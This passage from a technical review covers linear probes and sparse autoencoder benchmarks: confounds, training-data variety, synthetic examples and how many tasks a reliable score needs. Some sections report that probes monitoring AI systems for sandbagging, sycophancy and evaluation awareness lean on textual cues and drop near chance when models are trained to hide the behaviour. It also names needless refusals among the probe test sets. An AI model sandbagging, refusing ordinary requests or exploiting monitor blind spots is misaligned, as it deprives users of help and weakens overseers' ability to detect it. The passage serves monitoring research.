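The probes could partly detect position, but predicting success from position gave scores only slightly above guessing. The real probe scored higher than the within-position control on all 25 tasks for both models, though for Qwen on the task of judging causes, it scored only 0.524, against about 0.48 for the control.

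Position is therefore unlikely to explain most of the score, but other confounds remain possible. Some kinds of question may be easier to answer from an inserted activation. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested each probe on questions absent from its training data, so it could not score well by memorising individual questions, but it could still do so by recognising an easy kind.

### When the text gives the answer away

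Confounds matter particularly for probes that monitor AI systems, because these probes are often meant to catch behaviour that isn't evident from the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested such probes in three settings: sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. The text often contained direct evidence of the behaviour, such as a system prompt or the model's own written reasoning. Filtering out those tokens lowered the probes' AUC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. This kind of filtering is already standard in evaluations of monitors that read only a model's output.

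The study also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the probes' AUC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. For sandbagging it was 0.51, which is close to guessing, compared with 0.89. Other effects of the extra training could explain some of the drop, but the filtering results also suggest that the probes rely partly on explicit mentions of the behaviour. If a probe only detects an instruction to underperform, a program that reads the text could find the same instruction.

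Text-only baselines measure how much of a score such clues could explain. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) tested whether activations reveal a question's cognitive level, on a six-level scale used in education. A classifier that saw only weighted word counts reached 73%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Question length was roughly balanced across the levels, so the classifier must have relied mainly on vocabulary. The relevant baseline for a probe on this task is therefore 73%.

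A harder test uses examples whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such queries to test whether probes on Llama 3.1 8B could identify which capabilities a query requires. The probes got all three parts of the label right on 60% of the queries, while three text-based classifiers did so on 36% to 39%. This is good evidence that the probes used more than the cues available to those classifiers, although a better text classifier might narrow the gap.

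### Paired examples

Pairing each example with a version that differs, ideally, only in the concept removes many confounds at once. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) trained its toxicity probe on toxic sentences paired with detoxified rewrites. Because both versions of a sentence have the same topic, the probe can't use topic to tell the classes apart. But if the rewrites mostly replace insults and swear words, the probe could still learn to detect only those words.

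Even with strict pairing, a probe can detect something that goes with the named feature. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël put identical task text inside framings that either announced an evaluation or suggested ordinary use, and took the difference between the average activations as the probe's direction. With one pair of framings, directions from two separate halves of the tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of framings had a similarity of only 0.37. The pairing ruled out the task text as an explanation, but each direction still depended heavily on the wording of the framing.

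The wording also affected the conclusions. Noël compared one evaluation framing with three ordinary-use framings. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between probe score and model size was +0.94, −0.02 or −0.82, depending on the ordinary-use framing. Using more varied wordings can make the results depend less on any one of them.

Pairing the training examples doesn't fix a confounded test set either. The standard test set for these probes contrasts synthetic multiple-choice questions with real user requests. Noël found that surface form alone largely separates the two groups, and that a direction with no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

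### Balancing known confounds

Where natural pairs don't exist, an experimenter can balance the dataset so that a known confound is equally common in both classes. Suppose 820 of 1,000 AI texts end in a full stop, but only 180 of 1,000 human texts do. Keeping 180 texts of each kind with a full stop and 180 without leaves 720 of the original 2,000. The full stop then no longer predicts the class, so a latent that responds only to it falls to an AUC of 0.5. Trimming the endings would discard fewer texts, but many confounds, such as topic, can't be trimmed away. Balancing ten yes-or-no properties in every combination would require filling 1,024 groups in each class.

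Balancing also works only for confounds that the experimenter has thought of. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B's activations to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. It reached 100% accuracy, but each type of reasoning came from a different dataset, and one dataset had two answer options per question while the other two had four. When Sahoo and colleagues kept only the four-option datasets, the probe was still nearly perfect, presumably because those two datasets also differed in vocabulary and subject matter.

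They then used regression to remove everything in the activations that dataset source, number of options and response length could predict linearly. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, against 33.3% for guessing, and they concluded that the separation came entirely from format. The test can't support that conclusion, because each dataset corresponded to exactly one type of reasoning, so removing the source also removed the label. All three groups were left with almost the same average activation, and a logistic regression trained on balanced groups with equal averages does best with all its weights at zero. Accuracy would have dropped to chance even if the network had represented the type of reasoning perfectly. Separating the two explanations would require several datasets for each type of reasoning, or questions of every type in the same format.

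*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* pooled and balanced statements about cities, counterfactual statements and Spanish–English translations for its truth probe, because probes trained on simple facts often pick up a single topic such as geography. A cue specific to one source then can't explain a good score on all three, though a shared cue still could.

### Tests on shifted data

The experimenter can also keep the same training set and test the probe on data where the confound is likely to be absent. Kantamneni and colleagues did this for eight of their tasks, with 300 shifted examples each. They translated the text in three tasks, changed the names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in three more, and took harder versions of the grammar and entailment tasks from an existing benchmark.

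The latent for "living room" fell from an AUC of 0.99 on English text to 0.64 on French. It responded to the English phrase and didn't fire on the French translation at all, so it detected a real but narrower feature than the concept of a living room, rather than a confound in the usual sense. The researchers also had a language model rank each probe's eight latents by relevance and removed the less relevant ones. This raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the tasks, much less than the overall drop, so they concluded that spurious latents were not the main reason for the failures.

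A drop on shifted data therefore shows that a probe is less general than its label suggests, but telling a confound from a narrow feature requires further tests. A stable score rules out only the confounds that the shift removed. For example, if someone translated the human and AI texts into French but kept their final characters, the punctuation latent might classify them as well as before.

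## How does the variety of training examples change what a probe learns?

A probe can score badly on new data because its training set had no similar examples, even when the network represents the concept in that data. Researchers can enlarge a training set by adding new kinds of examples (breadth) or more examples of the kinds already present (depth). Several studies have found that breadth helps more, but how much it helps depends on the concept.

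### Breadth against depth

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, compared the two for probes that judge whether an answer is factually correct. They collected 49 datasets in 17 groups, such as trivia, summarisation and arithmetic, each with both correct and incorrect answers. They set aside three groups, containing eight datasets, for testing.

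A logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, was 82% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions. It was only 54% accurate on the eight test datasets, where guessing would score 50%. A probe trained on 41 datasets from the other 14 groups reached 69% on the same tests. The number of examples per dataset mattered far less. Training on ten examples from each dataset (about 410 in total) worked about as well as training on 800 from each (up to 32,800 in total).

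In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that their probes for answer correctness improved only modestly beyond 128 to 256 labelled examples. The probes did worse on other datasets, and worse still on datasets with a different answer format, such as multiple choice instead of short answers.

Training examples can also lack variety in length. Kramár and colleagues trained misuse probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, in which a harmful request sat next to large amounts of code. A probe that combines tokens with learned weights missed 88% of the long attacks. Adding long prompts to its training reduced this to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. A different design, found by an automated search, missed 4.8% after training only on short prompts, so a better way of combining tokens can partly make up for a missing kind of example.

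Some of that 88% may come from the threshold, which Kramár and colleagues set on short prompts. The same probe raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts, so its scores may have been lower on all long prompts. An AUC would have shown whether the probe still ranked the attacks above the harmless prompts.

Training a probe on many datasets doesn't guarantee that it will work on a new one. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained five types of probe on 28 datasets and tested them on a 29th, leaving out each dataset in turn. On one held-out dataset, all five types had an accuracy below 3%, far worse than guessing. The paper attributes this to a shift in the scale of the scores, which again makes a fixed threshold misleading. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested larger monitors, which are language models fine-tuned to flag misaligned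 behaviour. More varied training data reliably helped them catch scheming, but on some other test sets it did little or made them worse.

### Training on synthetic examples

Researchers rarely have many real examples of the behaviour they most want to detect, so they often have a language model write the training data. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, did this for conversations in which a mistake could cause significant harm. When they prompted GPT-4o directly, its examples relied too heavily on particular words. They then had it invent varied situations and write requests for each in different tones, lengths and languages.

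The resulting probes worked well on outside data such as medical transcripts. Adding just 32 examples from the target datasets improved them further. Even with 256 target examples, training on both them and the synthetic data worked better than training on the target examples alone.

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) asked how many synthetic examples a probe needs and what that number depends on. In an earlier study, *The impact of off-policy training data on probe generalisation* (2026), Kirch and colleagues examined training text that the monitored model did not write. According to Checkervarty, they found that the effect of the generation method varied greatly between behaviours and was largest for those defined by the intent of a reply rather than its surface form.

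Checkervarty compared three concepts on 14 test sets, each containing a different kind of conversation:

| Concept | What the label records | Kinds of conversation |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | whether much could go wrong in the situation | chatbot conversations, clinical documents, doctor–patient dialogues, tool-using agents |
| Harmful | whether the reply could hurt a person | AI systems making institutional decisions, personal dilemmas, requests that call for refusal, everyday requests |
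| Instruction-following | whether the reply does what the user asked | needless refusals, biased answers, contradicted sources, embellishment, and two kinds of reply that answer an earlier question |

Four language models wrote the training data from two prompts. The general prompt gave only the concept and one example, while the detailed prompt also described each kind of conversation in the tests. For each combination of model and prompt, Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 examples, with equal numbers of each label, and repeated the training on eight random draws for most sample sizes. The main experiments used activations from Gemma-3-27B, and further experiments used three smaller models.

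The table shows AUC on Gemma with detailed prompts, averaged over the test sets and the four generator models. The last column is the half-gain size, the number of training examples that gives half of the total improvement. It is a median over many fitted curves, including those for general prompts.

| Concept | 10 examples | 80 examples | 590 examples | Median half-gain size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
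| High-stakes | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 22 |
| Harmful | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 22 |
| Instruction-following | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 164 |

To find the half-gain size, Checkervarty fitted this curve to the AUC at each training size n:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets how steeply it rises. At n = m, the fraction equals half of U − L, so m is the half-gain size.

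Suppose two probes start at 0.50 and approach 0.95, with k = 1. The first has a half-gain size of 22 and reaches 0.85 after 80 examples. The second has a half-gain size of 164, so it reaches only 0.65 after 80 examples and needs about 590 to reach 0.85. They would perform equally well with enough data, but a comparison at 80 examples would make the second concept look much harder to read from the activations.

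The concept and the test set together explained 42% to 45% of the variance in the logarithm of the half-gain size. The generator, the prompt and the probed model explained less than 10% combined. Within instruction-following, however, the generator mattered about as much as the test set. Individual estimates are rough. For a third of the curves that rose, the 95% interval for m spanned more than a factor of ten.

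More examples from a narrow source can make a probe worse. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote instruction-following examples from the general prompt, the average AUC fell from 0.78 at 80 examples to 0.71 at 590. With the detailed prompt, the average rose from 0.80 to 0.88. From the larger general set, the probe probably learned more about patterns in the generator's writing than about the concept.

### How far one kind stands in for another

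The tests include six kinds of conversation for instruction-following and four for each of the other concepts, so instruction-following might need more data simply because it has more to cover. To test this, Checkervarty trained three sets of probes for each kind: one on only that kind, one on the whole mixed set, and one on the mixed set without that kind. It also trained another probe on one kind and tested it on the others to measure transfer AUC.

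Each cell below gives the median for generated examples, then for real ones. Because the cells are medians, the ratios don't exactly match the two columns before them.

| Concept | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, mixed set | Ratio | Share of gain without own kind | Transfer AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 7 / 12 | 8 / 16 | 1.2 / 1.5 | 95% / 95% | 0.98 / 0.87 |
| Harmful | 7 / 9 | 18 / 20 | 2.1 / 2.5 | 90% / 76% | 0.86 / 0.75 |
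| Instruction-following | 11 / 17 | 117 / 75 | 5.3 / 4.7 | 67% / 51% | 0.80 / 0.59 |

A probe needs about the same number of examples to learn a single kind under any of the three concepts. The concepts differ in how much examples of one kind help the probe learn the others. Under high-stakes, almost any example helps with every kind, so the mixed set is about as efficient as a set made for one kind. Under instruction-following, most of the mixed set does little for any particular kind.

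A clear case is the test for needless refusals, in which the user asks a harmless question and the assistant either answers it or declines for no good reason. The probe made half of its gain after about 7 examples when trained only on generated refusal examples, but it needed 49 from the mixed set. The detailed prompt spread its examples roughly evenly over six kinds, so those 49 would include about 8 refusal examples, close to the 7 that were enough on their own. The other 41 or so, about matters such as contradicted sources and embellishment, contributed very little. When trained on the rest of the set without any refusal examples, the probe made only 39% of the gain.

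The opposite was true of doctor–patient dialogues, one of the high-stakes kinds. The probe needed 11 doctor–patient examples but only about 6 from the mixed set, of which one or two would have been doctor–patient dialogues. Removing these dialogues from the mixed set increased the gain by 23%.

The result for refusals was less clear-cut with real examples. The mixed set still needed about six times as many examples as refusals alone, but it eventually produced 85% of the gain even with its refusals removed. The probe could therefore learn most of what it needed from the other kinds of examples, though slowly.

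Checkervarty estimates how much of the extra data needed for instruction-following is due to this lack of transfer. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the half-gain size for instruction-following exceeded that of the other two concepts by 0.99 with the mixed sets, but by only 0.21 with own-kind sets. By this estimate, the lack of transfer accounts for 0.78 of the 0.99 gap, or 79%. For real examples, the share is 66%. Per-kind difficulty therefore still plays a part, although the paper's title suggests otherwise.

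A weakness of the argument is that the result may depend on what the researcher counts as a kind. Checkervarty built each instruction-following test around a different way of failing, and probes might have transferred better between more similar failures. Checkervarty replies that the kinds within the other two concepts also differ greatly in situation and format. But with only three concepts, it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the concepts and how much from the choice of tests.

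The transfer AUC can help someone plan a training set before seeing any real data. If T is the transfer AUC and K is the number of kinds, Checkervarty estimates the ratio between the mixed and own-kind half-gain sizes as

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

If transfer is perfect, T and R are both 1. If transfer is no better than guessing, T is 0.5 and R equals K, so every kind needs its own examples. For instruction-following, the generated data give 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3.0, so a planner would expect to need about three times as many examples as for one kind. The measured ratio was 5.3. The estimate was within a factor of two for 12 of 14 kinds with real examples and 8 of 13 with generated ones. It ranks the three concepts correctly but can't rank the kinds within a concept.

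The effect of using several generators, rather than several kinds of example, depended on the concept being probed. Combining small sets from all four generators raised the average AUC for high-stakes from 0.84 to 0.94 but made little difference for harmful replies. For instruction-following, the combined set did worse than Llama-3.3-70B's set alone on four of the six kinds.

Generated examples can also lack something that real examples of the same kind contain. With real training examples of the same kind as the test, the fitted curves approached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 on every test. With generated examples, they levelled off lower, at a median of 0.84 for instruction-following. Adding more examples generated the same way couldn't close this gap, but changing the prompt could help. For one test, the best and worst of five prompts differed by 0.23 in AUC.

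### A general direction or several narrow ones

When a probe trained on many kinds of examples works on all of them, it may have found one general feature, or it may have combined several narrow ones. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, using statements that were true or false in five ways, such as by definition, as facts about the world or within a fictional story. Probes trained on one type generally worked on the other four, but had an AUC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. They did equally badly when a prompt told the model to act as a dishonest person, so that true statements broke the user's expectations.

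Even so, a single linear probe trained on all the types did about as well on each type as the best probe trained for it. So some direction in the activations separated honest from dishonest cases across all the types, but probes trained on narrower sets had not found it. Ying and colleagues also found directions that worked for only one type. They removed the directions that worked across all types, then trained new probes on what was left. These probes still did well on their own type but were close to chance on the others.

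The intervention results suggest that the general direction may be a sum of narrow ones. On factual questions, pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations along most of the narrow directions slightly increased its preference for the correct answer, while pushing them along the general direction slightly reduced it. The effects were small, and the factual test favoured directions learned from factual data. Even so, a general probe that works everywhere is only weak evidence that the network uses one general feature.

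Ying and colleagues could explain almost all the variation in transfer by comparing the weights of two probes, one trained on the source data and one on the target data. They used a version of cosine similarity that takes account of how the activations vary:

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. Suppose the activations have two dimensions, with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Their weighted similarity is 0.83, because they disagree only on the dimension that varies much less. In the experiments, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUC, compared with 56% for the ordinary one.

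The weighted measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes its success less surprising. It also requires a probe trained on the target data, so it can explain a transfer failure but can't predict one before anyone has labelled target examples. Checkervarty's results also suggest that the ordinary angle between probe directions is a poor guide to transfer. The directions for different kinds were about equally far apart under all three concepts, but probes transferred between kinds much better under high-stakes than under instruction-following.

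Some behaviours come in distinct kinds, and a probe trained on one kind can transfer poorly to another. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) found that five sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, with good transfer within each and poor transfer between them. Five deception datasets showed no such split. Limiting the probe to three directions, which they derived from how the model plays different characters, improved transfer between the clusters. The sycophancy test sets had only 22 to 40 examples. With 40 examples, the AUC of a probe that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.09, so small differences between individual pairs of datasets mean little.

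### Reading a low score on new data

A low score on new data may mean that the network doesn't represent the feature there, or that the training set missed a kind of example. To tell which, an experimenter can train a second probe on part of the new data and test both probes on the rest. If the second probe does well, the activations contain information that a probe can use, but the first probe didn't learn to do so from its training set. Checkervarty made this comparison for all three concepts on Gemma-3-27B. Probes trained on the test distributions averaged about 0.98, so the lower scores of probes trained on synthetic data were due to that data.

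Liu and colleagues' test datasets included XSum, a dataset of news summaries. A logistic regression probe trained on the 41 other datasets was right 64% of the time on XSum. Adding another summarisation dataset to the training set raised accuracy only to 66%. A probe trained on all 49 datasets, including XSum's own training examples, reached 90%.

The first probe's low score therefore didn't show that the network lacked the information. Missing examples explain part of the logistic regression probe's shortfall, but some of it must have come from how the probe was fitted, because a simpler probe trained on the same 41 datasets reached 76% on XSum. The simpler probe uses the difference between the average activations of correct and incorrect answers.

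The 90% may also partly reflect confounds in the new training data. Liu and colleagues took the correct XSum summaries from the original dataset but had GPT-4 write the incorrect ones, so the probe could have scored well partly by recognising GPT-4's style. Training on the other summarisation dataset, which was built the same way, barely helped on XSum. That is evidence against a cue shared by both datasets, but the probe could still have learned one specific to XSum.

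If the second probe also does badly, the feature may be absent, or the probe may have had too few examples. On real instruction-following data, Checkervarty's probes averaged 0.79 after 80 examples and 0.97 after 300, so someone who stopped at 80 could have wrongly concluded that Gemma represents the concept poorly. The information could also be encoded non-linearly or at another layer.

Without the second probe, it can be impossible to tell why a probe failed. On Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in Checkervarty's study, instruction-following probes hardly improved with more synthetic examples. The model may be too small to represent whether a reply follows an instruction, or the synthetic examples may not have brought out that representation. The 0.98 ceiling came from Gemma-3-27B, so it doesn't show which explanation is right for the smaller model.

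## How many probe tasks does a reliable score need?

The number depends on how small a difference the experimenter wants to detect and how similar the tasks are. Under the assumptions below, about 50 unrelated tasks are usually enough to detect a difference of 0.02 between two SAEs, but detecting a difference of 0.005 requires nearly 800. Existing suites contain many similar tasks, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks would.

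### A suite as a sample of tasks

Researchers who report that one SAE recovers features better than another usually mean the claim to cover concepts beyond those in their suite. A team that chose different occupations or phrases could get a different average. When each probe uses one latent (k = 1), a suite of 113 tasks tests at most 113 latents, or less than 0.2% of a dictionary of 65,000.

To compare SAEs A and B, subtract B's score from A's on each task and average the differences. If the m tasks are independent draws from some larger pool, and the differences have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the average is

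SE = σ / √m

With σ = 0.05, the standard error is 0.022 for 5 tasks and 0.005 for 113. An observed gap has to be about twice the standard error to be reliable, or nearly three times with 5 tasks, because five differences give only a rough estimate of σ. The smallest reliable gap is therefore about 0.06 for 5 tasks and 0.009 for 113.

Subtracting the two SAEs' scores on each task removes much of the variation caused by some tasks being hard for every SAE. Suppose each SAE's scores have a standard deviation of 0.12 across tasks, and the two SAEs' scores have a correlation of 0.91. The differences have a standard deviation of only about 0.05. With 5 tasks, treating the two sets of scores as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 0.076, which is more than three times too large.

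By the same formula, an experimenter needs about (2.8σ/δ)² independent tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level. With σ = 0.05, that is 49 tasks for a difference of 0.02, 196 for 0.01 and 784 for 0.005.

These counts should leave out tasks that every SAE solves perfectly. Suppose SAE A leads SAE B by 0.02 on average over ten informative tasks, with a standard error of 0.016. Adding 103 tasks on which both SAEs score 1.0 cuts the standard error to 0.0014 but also cuts the average lead to 0.0018, so the lead is still only about 1.2 standard errors.

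The formula also assumes random sampling, but people who build suites choose concepts that already have labelled datasets. If SAEs do unusually well or badly on such concepts, adding more concepts of the same kind won't remove the bias.

### Similar tasks count for less

Suppose that when A has an unusually large lead on one task, it tends to have one on the others too. If every pair of differences has correlation ρ, the variance of the average includes m(m − 1) covariance terms as well as the m variances, and the standard error becomes

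SE = (σ / √m) × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the scores on m tasks have pairwise correlation ρ, their mean has the same standard error as the mean of m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent scores. This is the effective number of tasks. For 113 tasks with ρ = 0.1, the effective number is about nine, and the standard error is 0.016, compared with 0.005 if the tasks were independent. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 in this case, so increasing the number of tasks to 1,000 would raise it by less than one.

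In a real suite, the correlation is probably concentrated in groups of tasks that share a dataset. For example, an SAE with good latents for biographies may do well on every occupation task. The 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues list include 21 on two-word phrases, nine on facts from Wikidata (six of them occupations) and five on headlines. Another 51 come in sets of three, such as three kinds of cancer, three US states or three sports. Only 23 tasks have no obvious relation to another on the list.

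If tasks correlate at ρ within a group and not at all between groups, the effective number is

m² / (m + ρ Σ g(g − 1))

where g is the number of tasks in each group. The table applies this to three suites with assumed values of ρ.

| Suite | Tasks | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 61 | 31 | 11 | 6 |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 35 | 22 | 9 | 5 |
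| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 | 73 | 30 | 17 |

The calculation treats the question-answering and miscellaneous tasks in the first suite as unrelated, and it assumes that the second suite has seven tasks from each of the five datasets.

In the largest suite, the 21 phrase tasks cause about two thirds of the loss in the effective number of tasks. With ρ = 0.5, removing 18 of them would raise the effective number from 30 to 46, even though only 95 tasks would remain. Adding more phrase or language tasks would therefore provide little of the breadth that Gao and colleagues called for.

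*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) suggests how large such correlations can be, though it studied AI agents rather than probes. It analysed results on 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks and split a model's advantage into two parts. On the scale of the fitted statistical model, the part common to all tasks in a benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.52, and the part specific to each task had a standard deviation of 0.88. Adding tasks from the same benchmark averages out only the second part. These figures imply a correlation of 0.26 between tasks in the same benchmark, so even an unlimited number of them would count as only about four independent tasks. The 0.52 is a loose estimate (95% interval 0.12 to 0.80), and the calculation ignores differences between the programs that run the agents.

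An experimenter who doesn't know the correlations can average the differences within each dataset, then compute the standard error from those averages. With five datasets, this treats the suite as having five observations, no matter how many yes-or-no tasks it contains.

### Rerunning the evaluation

Scores can also change when the tasks and the SAE stay the same. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured this reseed noise by running SAEBench's evaluations five times on one published SAE, with a different random seed each time. The SAE had about 65,000 latents and came from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. No run reused another run's stored activations.

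SAEBench now has two versions of sparse probing. The original uses five datasets. Chanin counts these as five tasks, but Karvonen and colleagues split them into 35 yes-or-no tasks. The newer version uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues.

| Version | Latents per probe (k) | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over reseeds | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 datasets | 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
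| 113 tasks | 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 5 datasets | 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| 113 tasks | 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The last column applies when an experimenter evaluates each of two SAEs once. If one score has standard deviation s, the difference between two scores has standard deviation s√2. Because Chanin estimated s from only five runs, the 95% threshold uses a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

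smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × s√2 = 3.93s

At k = 1, the five-dataset version therefore can't reliably detect a difference of 0.03 between two SAEs from single runs, while the 113-task version easily can. Averaging three runs per SAE lowers the threshold to about 2.3s, or 0.020 for the five-dataset version at k = 1, using the formula in the audit's appendix. The appendix gives 1.6s, but that would be right only if the true standard deviation were known exactly.

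The improvement can't be credited to the number of tasks alone, because the 113-task version also changed how the probes are regularised, using cross-validation to set a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. Going from 35 to 113 independent tasks should cut the noise by a factor of 1.8, or by 4.8 if the original 35 count as only five independent tasks. The thresholds fell by a factor of about nine at k = 1 and only 1.5 at k = 5, so the number of tasks doesn't explain the pattern well. The larger fall at k = 1 may be because a new seed can change which latent the method selects, which matters most when the probe has only one. Changing the tasks and the regularisation separately could show how much each contributed.

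The size of the gain also depends on the SAE. Chanin's appendix gives these standard deviations for four published SAEs:

| SAE | 5 datasets, k = 1 | 113 tasks, k = 1 | 5 datasets, k = 5 | 113 tasks, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 latents | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 latents | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 latents | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
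| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 latents | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

On the Llama SAE, the two versions were equally noisy at k = 1. With only five runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so small differences in this table mean little.

A low reseed threshold shows only that a small gap would reappear on the same tasks. For the 113-task version at k = 1, the threshold is 0.004, but the smallest gap that would generalise to other tasks is about 0.009 by the earlier calculation, or more if the tasks are correlated. A gap of 0.006 could therefore be repeatable on the same tasks and still reverse on others.

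### Telling trained SAEs apart

In a second test, Chanin checked whether the scores can distinguish SAEs that differ in known ways. The easier comparison used four very different SAEs. Chanin trained Matryoshka and BatchTopK designs, each with one version at 50 active latents and one at 100. BatchTopK keeps the largest latent values across a batch of activations. Chanin scored the SAEs repeatedly during training and divided the spread in scores between them by the jitter from one checkpoint to the next.

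This ratio was 5.4 to 6.6 for the 113-task version, depending on k. For the five-dataset version, it fell from 4.2 at k = 1 to 2.8 at k = 10. Both versions can therefore distinguish these SAEs, though reconstruction error distinguished them much more clearly, with a ratio of 14.2. Each SAE was trained only once, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the spread would remain after retraining.

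The harder comparison used four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in the number of nested dictionary sizes sampled at each training step. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds and took nine scores per run after a warm-up period, which gave 108 scores per metric. In the appendix, Chanin splits the variance of those scores into differences between the variants' averages, differences between training seeds within a variant, and changes between checkpoints within a run.

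| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| 113 tasks, k = 1 | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| 113 tasks, k = 2 | 15% | 34% | 50% |
| 113 tasks, k = 5 | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| 5 datasets, k = 1 | 5% | 71% | 24% |
| 5 datasets, k = 5 | 9% | 64% | 26% |

In simulations of pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 20% in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials, but it exceeded 5% in about a fifth. The variant's share exceeded 20% for only seven of the 34 metrics, including the 113-task version at k = 1 and k = 5. The checkpoint share includes real improvement during training as well as jitter, so the variant's share may be too low for metrics that improve steadily.

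Training seeds also affect the variant column, since each variant's average comes from only three runs. If the variants were equally good, seed noise alone would make the variance in that column about a third of that in the seed column. For the five-dataset version at k = 1, that would be about 24%, but the observed share was 5%, so there is no sign that this version detected any difference between variants. For the 113-task version at k = 1, seed noise would explain only about 3%, and the observed share was 27%. But at k = 2 the 113-task version looks no better than noise by this test, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the results for k = 1 and k = 5.

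On nine of the 34 metrics, including the five-dataset version at k = 1 and the 113-task version at k = 16, each of the three training seeds had a different best variant. This illustrates what can happen to someone who trains each variant once, but it isn't separate evidence of noise. Chanin points out that winners chosen at random would all differ about 38% of the time, or on about 13 of the 34 metrics.

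Two metrics can each give consistent results across seeds and still disagree with each other. On all three seeds, the variant with one sampled size had lower reconstruction error, while the variant with two scored higher on the 113-task version at k = 5.

### What more tasks can't fix

Rerunning the evaluation, retraining the SAE and choosing other tasks each change the score, and they require different remedies. If an experimenter compares two training methods with R training runs per method and E evaluations per run, the variance of the difference is roughly

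2σ²_eval / (RE) + 2σ²_train / R + σ² / m_eff

Here σ_eval is the reseed noise, σ_train is the variation between training runs that is shared by all tasks, and m_eff is the effective number of tasks. Suppose σ_eval is 0.001, σ_train is 0.01, σ is 0.05 and m_eff is 30. With one training run and one evaluation, the standard error is 0.017. Ten times as many effective tasks would lower it only to about 0.015, while five training runs per method would lower it to 0.011. Repeating the evaluation would make almost no difference.

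Retraining can change an SAE considerably. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, counted a latent as shared if a second training run contained a latent with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). In five models, 47% to 63% of all latents were shared. Among the 50 latents whose removal most damaged the model's predictions, 5% to 11% were shared.

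They traced the lower figure to a single direction that carried most of the variance in the activations, which each run had split among different latents. Handling that direction separately raised the figure for the top 50 to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models, but sharing across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%. The best latent for a task in one run may therefore have no close match in the next. Another latent may predict the label just as well, though, so these figures don't directly measure how much probe scores change between runs.

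Someone claiming that a new training method is better needs to retrain the SAEs, but someone choosing between two existing SAEs doesn't. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each method at several sparsity levels to guard against statistical noise. A lead at all six levels they used would be some evidence that the result didn't come from a lucky training run. However, all six comparisons use the same tasks, so the choice of tasks could cause the same error in all of them.

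### Weights and rankings

A plain average gives more weight to a concept that has many similar tasks. Suppose A leads B by 0.03 on each of the 21 phrase tasks in the 113-task suite and trails by 0.005 on each of the other 92. A's plain average is then 0.0015 higher than B's. If the tasks are first averaged within each of the 45 groups used for the table of effective numbers, B's average is 0.004 higher.

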